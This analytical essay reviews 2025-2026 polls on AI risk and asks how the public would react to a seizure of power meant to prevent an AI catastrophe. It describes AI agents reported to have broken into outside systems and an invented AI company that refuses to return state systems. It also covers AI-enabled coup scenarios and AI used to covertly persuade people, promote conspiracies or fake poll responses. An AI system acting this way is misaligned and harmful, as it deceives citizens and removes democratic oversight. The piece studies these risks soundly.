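In a national poll released on 30 September 2026, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. This is apparently the Politico poll that Landymore (2026) describes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Landymore's title overstates the result, since a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

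The phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even small risks, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% might both say they are somewhat concerned. The share who are very concerned, 38%, is a better measure of how many people find the prospect alarming.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Most Americans do worry about AI acting on its own when asked about it separately, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

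An older survey suggests that answers about extinction partly express a general unease. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), based on interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents rated how good a reason each of six risks was not to develop "Superhuman AI". Human extinction was a good reason according to 66% of them, and the "transformation of human society and values" was according to 61%. If respondents had weighed each risk separately, the two figures would presumably be further apart. Respondents had also just read that critics warn of "extreme risks", which may have raised all six figures, although the same text mentioned enormous benefits.

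### A serious risk that is not yet an emergency

The economy, healthcare and the Iran war, rather than AI, led voters' concerns before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and that concern about it reached a new high in early October. An AP-NORC survey cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Asking people to name problems in their own words would be a stricter test, and AI would probably rank no higher, because reminding people of an issue tends to make it seem more important.

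One reason for the gap is that in a poll about AI, the pollster rather than the respondent chooses the subject. Only about half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had often thought about AI's long-term effects on society, but a majority said they were concerned about those effects. Respondents also expected superhuman AI to arrive much later than AI that matches human experts.

People also see more danger to others than to themselves. Nearly eight in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, according to a Bentley-Gallup survey that Semafor reported in July 2026. But Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. Both answers could be accurate, since most workers might keep their jobs even if the total fell. This difference helps explain why a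 danger to the country may not feel like a crisis in people's own lives.

Telling a pollster that AI might destroy humanity doesn't commit anyone to voting on that concern. Someone can sincerely say it and still vote based on her heating bill, because the bill is due this month and she doesn't know which candidate could prevent the catastrophe. People react more strongly to AI projects near their homes. EconoTimes cites another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

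These polls did not measure whether people think ordinary politics could handle the danger, but they mostly support measures that a legislature could pass in the normal way.

### What people want done

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

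Many people are also dissatisfied with the government's efforts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

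Support for a government takeover is harder to judge. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a survey about forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public wealth fund. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), from the People's Policy Project, a think tank that favours public ownership, reports that far more Democratic voters support public ownership and operation of AI than oppose it. Either policy could be passed through the normal legislative process, and wanting a share of the profits doesn't mean agreeing to let officials seize the companies' computers.

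| Measure | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down | 86% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three-quarters | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 |
| Give half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | Stanciuc, July 2026 |
| Pause immediately until AI is proved safe | Just under two-thirds | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 |
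| Slow down (one of four options) | 47% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |

The two figures for halting development differ mainly because the pollsters asked the question differently. Bryson Gillette had people rate each approach separately, so they could support several, and at least a third must have backed both an immediate pause and slow, regulated development. Quinnipiac made people choose between approaches, so its 30% is the better estimate of how many prefer stopping to slowing down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

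No question in these polls mentioned licences by name. The closest option, Bryson Gillette's "regulation like pharmaceuticals", was among the three most popular approaches. Drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new medicine.

### Whom people trust to control AI

No institution has majority support to oversee AI. Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 15 December 2025. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). About one in ten wanted no regulation.

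Industry came first only because the votes for elected government, which add up to 61%, were split three ways. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Bentley-Gallup survey only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Scientists get more support when a pollster offers them as an option. Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how companies develop advanced AI. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with the technology companies fourth. But people who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first. One in five of all respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

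Politicians get low ratings on AI. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. In the same poll, 23% said the Democrats would do a better job, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% said neither party could be trusted. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters had already found distrust of both parties in early March (The Washington Times, 2026).

Americans distrust politicians but are not keen to replace them with AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that people still prefer humans to make consequential decisions. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 65% said that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Neither survey asked people to choose between AI and a politician they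 despise, and that question could produce a different answer.

Support for experts is stronger, as it was among Spaniards during the pandemic. But wanting scientists to decide how companies develop AI is much narrower than wanting them to govern.

### The nine-country study of military AI

Fox's question did not offer the army as an overseer. The nearest evidence on the army comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which studied what people think of soldiers using AI. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

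Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images of enemy supply routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The defence system had the lowest rating in every country, but its average was below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom.

Participants also rated four possible benefits of AI and four risks: mass unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and an existential threat to humanity. People who saw more risk were slightly more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support, so a person who scored 7 on risk would be about 0.6 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person who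 scored 1. Support rose far more with perceived benefits, by 0.45 points for each point.

"Otherwise similar" people in this model see the same benefits in AI and are equally hawkish, meaning equally willing to use military force. The model therefore does not show that worried people as a whole are more supportive of military AI than everyone else.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may conclude that their own army needs it because rival armies will have it. Alternatively, people who rate AI as high risk may be expressing a belief that it matters, since a person can consider it both promising and dangerous. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

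Some participants may also tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. This could partly explain why confidence in the international order was also linked to support for military AI, by the same 0.10 points and again contrary to the researchers' prediction. But moral opposition to autonomous weapons had no clear link to overall support, which counts against this explanation.

The finding provides little direct evidence about support for handing power to the state. All six uses involved enemies or combat, and none had soldiers running AI companies or governing. People can admire an army without wanting it in charge, as was true of many Egyptians in spring 2013. Only one of the four risks was existential, so the study does not isolate people who fear extinction.

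It does undermine the assumption that people who fear AI will want to keep it away from the state. If the first explanation is right, warnings about AI could make some people more eager for their own government to have it. A survey experiment could test this by showing a warning to only some respondents before asking everyone who should control AI.

### Party, age and country

Americans' views of AI danger differ by party, more on some questions than others. The table combines the AP-NORC results with late-spring polls by YouGov (2026) and figures for 18 to 21 September from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

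| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026) | 76% | not given | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, 18–21 September 2026) | 53% | 45% | 29% |

Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Some people may be adopting their own side's position, since Trump has opposed slowing AI down for fear of losing ground to China. But similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control.

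Younger Americans are more wary of AI than older ones in some polls but not in others. Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want slower development. But YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to say the pace was about right (28% to 18%). Younger voters were also more willing to let the industry supervise itself, while those over 65 preferred Congress.

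Differences between countries are modest, at least on military AI. In the nine-country study, about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within them. Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe. The study did not compare fear of catastrophe across countries, so these results may not apply to it.

### Did opinion change in September 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In September, researchers resigned publicly and warned of catastrophe. Ortutay and Sanders write that even leaders of the companies were calling for a slowdown.

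The clearest before-and-after comparison shows no change. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In late September the figure was 53%. The share who say AI is moving too fast does not seem to have jumped either. YouGov found 71% in May and AP-NORC found 64% in September, but the pollsters and wording differ, so this is not good evidence of a fall.

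Fear of catastrophe may still have grown. YouGov described American concern as rising quickly in mid-September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain that month. Quinnipiac's question about daily life could easily miss such a change, because someone can become more afraid of extinction and still find a chatbot useful at work.

But attitudes toward AI had already been growing more negative for at least a year. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in July 2026. YouGov's figures on extinction span three years, so the increase among liberals could have happened well before the September warnings.

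## How might the public respond to a seizure justified as preventing an AI catastrophe?

Officials who seized AI companies without legal authority would probably win the most public support, and an AI company that took over the work of the state would probably win the least. No published survey or experiment appears to have measured reactions to a seizure justified as preventing an AI catastrophe, so any forecast, including this one, is an inference from past takeovers and polls on AI.

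### What writers on AI-enabled coups expect from the public

People who write about AI and coups have mostly asked how someone could take power without the public's help. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a coup today requires the cooperation of human soldiers, but that a leader with an army of obedient machines might not need anyone's cooperation. In one of its invented scenarios, the head of a government AI project surrounds the White House with combat robots as the president is about to escalate a foreign conflict. He promises "a more rational governance structure" but does not promise to give up power, so this would not be a custodial seizure.

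Public opinion matters more in Forethought's scenario of a self-coup. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and uses the technology to win elections by landslides. He then stages a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, which people blame on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he has so much influence over the public that he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. Forethought assumes AI could sway people this much, so the scenario is not evidence that it could.

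Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought study, also says in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025) that a head of state starts with a legitimacy that officers lack, and that a coup gains credibility when nobody visibly opposes it. South Korea's President Yoon had that legitimacy but faced visible opposition.

In these scenarios AI is the means of taking power, whereas in a seizure meant to prevent a catastrophe it is the stated reason, although the same person could use it as both. Until machines replace most soldiers and officials, anyone who seizes power will need people to cooperate, and those people will care what the public thinks.

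### Four possible seizures

The four cases below are invented, and the polling that bears on them is mostly American.

- Scientists warn that a company's next AI system could escape human control. Congress refuses to stop the project, so the president suspends Congress.
- A government pushes ahead with a similar system despite the warnings, and the army removes it.
- A cyberattack by an AI system disables government computers. An AI company restores payments, benefits and police records on its own machines, then refuses to hand them back until it judges that doing so is safe.
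- Officials send armed agents to take over the data centres of the leading AI companies, though no law allows it, and say they will give them up once the danger has passed.

The company's takeover isn't a coup by the usual definition, because the company isn't part of the state. The officials leave the legislature and the courts in place, so many people might not see their action as a seizure of power.

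The table rates each case on six conditions that seem to have mattered in past takeovers. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | President suspends Congress | Army removes the government | AI company runs state functions | Officials seize AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt harm | Low, only a warning | Low, only a warning | High, everyone noticed the outage | Medium, companies have admitted that their agents broke into outside systems |
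| Blamed incumbent | Medium, a Congress that would not act | High, a government that ignored warnings | Medium, a state that lost its own systems | High, the companies' leaders |
| Trusted guardian | Medium, trusted by his own voters | High where people trust the army | Low | Medium, depends on which officials |
| Organised backers | High, a party and much of the state | Medium, the army and perhaps the opposition | Low, staff and dependent customers | Medium, unions and campaigners |
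| Believable end date | Low, nobody can say when the danger ends | Medium, the army can promise an election | Low, the state may be unable to manage without the company | Medium, they could hand over to a regulator |
| Party loyalty | Very strong | Strong, depends on who was in office | Weak | Moderate |

The president's main difficulty is explaining why he had to close Congress to stop one project. He would probably keep much of his own party and persuade few others. In 2017 nearly 15% of Americans would have let a president close Congress in very difficult times, so the AI danger would have to double that share just to reach 30%. PsyPost's *Millions of Americans support arresting president's critics and suspending Congress, survey suggests* describes a nationally representative survey from 2025, but the "millions" in its title could be a small share of the public, since 1% of American adults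 is more than two million people.

An army could win more public support where people already see it as a guardian, as many Egyptians did in 2013. It would also have a single, visible government to blame. But if that government had been racing to build AI for national defence, people would have reason to wonder whether the generals would shut the project down.

The AI company has the most obvious crisis to cite, but people would probably hold AI companies responsible for it, and most Americans already distrust the companies' leaders. But public support may matter less here than in the other three cases, because people can detest the company and still not want anyone to switch off the computers that deliver their pensions. Polls would show opposition, but people might not protest.

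Officials who seized the AI companies would have a target that is unpopular in both parties. On 15 September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at a Future of Life Institute meeting in Washington. Botvinick (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, describes the event and warns that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use the technology to dominate everyone else. Matthew Botvinick works at Anthropic, one of the companies people are angry at, although he writes in a personal capacity.

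His warning still deserves attention, because Forethought's self-coup scenario also begins when a head of state brings all advanced AI under one agency. Officials who took over the companies would control the best AI systems in the country. People would resist this kind of seizure least, but it could give those officials the means to carry out a second one that people would resist much more.

### The case for wide support

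A disaster could change public opinion within days. Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They expect the event to be a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. People would understand that kind of harm without an expert's explanation, and those in a city without water might well be as willing to accept emergency measures as Spaniards were in March 2020.

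Many Americans trust neither party on AI, so people would also have little faith in anyone who could respond lawfully. Someone who thinks AI companies are dangerous and control Congress may conclude that only an illegal act will work.

The public might trust experts who endorsed a seizure more than the politicians carrying it out. If well-known AI scientists stood beside a president as he announced the closure of a laboratory, they might win over people who trust science but would never support a strongman for his own sake, as the German and Spanish experiment on crises suggests. The scientists could also accuse a company of something specific, such as hiding a failed safety test.

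However, a disaster would also make lawful action easier. A legislature that had argued about AI for years might pass an emergency law within a week of a blackout. A disaster would produce wide support for a seizure only if people believed that the legislature, the courts and the regulators were still failing afterwards.

### The case for thin support

If no disaster had occurred, the danger would still be a prediction, and voters rank AI well below the cost of living. But their low interest might help whoever seized power. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how campaigners talk about AI risk, points out that when the public does not consider an issue important, elites and institutions have more influence over policy than voters do. Few people would march in support of a president who closed Congress over a warning about AI, but seizing a data centre might not draw many protesters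 either.

Experts would probably disagree in public. Doctors argued about Covid policy, but they agreed that the virus existed and was killing people. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, so if a president presented scientists who supported the seizure, as many others would soon contradict them publicly. Many of the best-informed experts also work or have worked for AI companies, which gives people on every side a reason to suspect some experts' motives.

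Whoever seized power could also use the dangerous AI system they took over, whereas a general who defeats an insurgency doesn't gain control of the insurgents. People wouldn't need to understand the technology to ask why a president who called a system too dangerous to exist had kept it. Destroying it in front of witnesses would show that the president didn't plan to use it, but few rulers would want to do that if foreign rivals were building one too.

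Partisanship is probably the biggest obstacle to public support. Democrats are already much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. If a Democratic president seized power, citing those risks, many Republicans would presumably decide the danger was an excuse, and some Democrats who now take it seriously would doubt it if a Republican president did the same.

People who want AI controlled may not want anything as drastic as a seizure of power. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to an outright ban or no rules.

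On balance, public support seems likely to be thin as long as nothing has visibly gone wrong. After a disaster, majority support is quite plausible for a few weeks, especially for a seizure of the AI companies. It would probably fade with the danger, as support for pandemic restrictions did in 2020, but by then the people in charge might not need public support to stay in power.

### What evidence would decide between them

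The most useful evidence would come from asking the same people, before and after a serious AI incident, whether they would accept a takeover. If the share who would accept one barely changed after a blackout caused by AI, the main argument for expecting wide support would fail. If the share rose sharply and stayed high for a year, the comparison with Covid would be misleading.

Pollsters could also ask whom people blame. Anger at a company would help officials who seized it, but would do little to help a general who wanted to replace the president. Offering a lawful remedy alongside the unlawful one would be even more useful, because people may answer "Should the president close Congress to stop this?" differently if they can choose an emergency law instead.

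The effect of partisanship is easier to test, by asking Republicans whether they would accept a Democratic president's seizure of an AI laboratory. If a third would, people must be responding to the danger itself, but if almost none would, the president's support comes mostly from people who already backed him.

### How AI could persuade people to accept a seizure

Someone who controlled a widely used chatbot could try to use it to talk people into supporting a takeover. AI is good at persuasion under test conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted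 a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. The table shows how many points each group of humans moved people, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
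| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which conversations contained more false claims. A ruler with a weak case could therefore still benefit from using AI to persuade the public.

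In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may tell us little about larger decisions. If so, the result may also tell us little about whether AI could persuade people to support a coup.

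Most of the persuasive effect wears off. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

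Persuasion is much weaker outside an explicit debate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on the policy by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

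Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion having influence outside studies, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that real-world influence may be harder to achieve. Linch describes a partial exception, a covert experiment on a Reddit forum in which AI accounts changed more minds than about 98% of human users did, sometimes while posing as people such as a trauma counsellor. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged.

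A seizure of power could remove the obstacle that Velez and colleagues identify, because people would start the conversation themselves and pay attention. An economic policy may seldom come up in everyday chatbot use, but on the night a president closed Congress, millions of people would ask their chatbots what was happening and whether it was legal. The persuasive effect would not need to last for months, since army commanders choose sides within hours. Keeping people's consent through two years of custody would be harder, because the chatbot would have to keep persuading them as deadlines passed.

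The AI company in the third scenario is the least trusted of the four claimants, but it would have the best tools for persuading the public. A president or an official would need a company's help or would have to take one over first. Competition gives people some protection, since a rival's chatbot could contradict the official story. Openness might also help, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, merely labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to have that effect.

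### False pretexts and invented crowds

A ruler could also use AI to spread a false account of the danger. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI system discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The system argued for or against the theory, and could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. A president could try the same method to make people blame a laboratory for a cyberattack that his own officials had carried out.

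Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the effect, that telling the system to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and that one leading model almost always refused to promote them. These defences depend on who is in control, because someone who runs the company can change the instructions, and corrections can't help if everyone who could publish them is in prison.

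A ruler who seized power might find it easier to fake public support than to win it. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports research showing that AI can evade detection in public surveys and could rig polls. The ruler could then cite an online poll showing 70% approval of the takeover, even though AI had produced many of the responses. Opt-in polls are the most vulnerable, while door-to-door interviews would avoid this problem. Tamarod's claim of 22 million signatures suggests that an unverified number can spread widely even without AI.

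In Forethought's scenario of a military coup, the public plays no part. Officers hack an AI system that the armed forces rely on for advice and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad military support. Fabricated video of a cheering crowd could have the same effect on commanders, at least until someone checked whether the crowd was real.

Real crowds are harder to produce. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinion, but in such research AI has prompted actions such as signing petitions and giving money. It takes much more than a persuasive conversation to get people to go out and face soldiers, or to cheer them while others are shooting.

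### An experiment that would test public support

Researchers could test much of this with a survey experiment. Each participant would read a short news story about an illegal seizure of power, with four details chosen at random.

| Detail | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The president suspends Congress; the army removes the president; an AI company keeps control of government systems; officials seize AI companies |
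| Visible harm | An AI system has cut off power to several cities for three days; scientists warn that it could, but nothing has happened yet |
| Expert agreement | Nearly all leading AI scientists say the danger is real; they are evenly divided |
| Promised term | Power will be returned on a fixed date six months away; power will be returned when the danger has passed |

That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 stories. Each should also name the president's party, chosen at random, because participants who aren't told may picture a leader from their own party. Participants would then say whether they support the seizure, and whether they would rather reverse it and have Congress pass an emergency law. The second question would help separate support for the takeover itself from a general wish for the government to act.

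The sample has to be large enough to detect a modest effect. Suppose 30% support the seizure when experts are divided and 35% do when they agree. A starting point of 30% is reasonable, since 28% of Americans told LAPOP in 2017 that a lot of corruption would justify a coup. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Those two choices give the standard multipliers 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of people needed in each group is:

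(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

Comparing two groups therefore requires about 2,740 people. The same sample can also test the effects of visible harm and the promised term, because each of those details also splits the whole sample in half. Comparing any two of the four claimants requires 1,370 people per claimant, or about 5,480 in all. A sample of that size could detect differences of about 3.5 points in the tests of harm, experts and term.

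Testing whether one detail changes the effect of another takes far more people than testing one detail alone. For example, expert agreement might raise support by five points after a blackout but have no effect before one. Detecting that difference would take about 11,000 people, four times as many as detecting a simple five-point effect. The researchers should therefore decide in advance which combination matters most.

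If promising a fixed date for giving up power added nothing to support, that would suggest that people were responding to the danger or the claimant, and that rulers gain little by naming a date. If the date added ten points, the public would be at risk of being won over by a promise that past juntas have often broken.

Participants should come from a randomly recruited panel, partly to keep AI systems from answering in their place. If a serious AI incident such as a blackout occurred, the researchers could interview the same people again to learn whether a real incident changes minds more than an imagined one.
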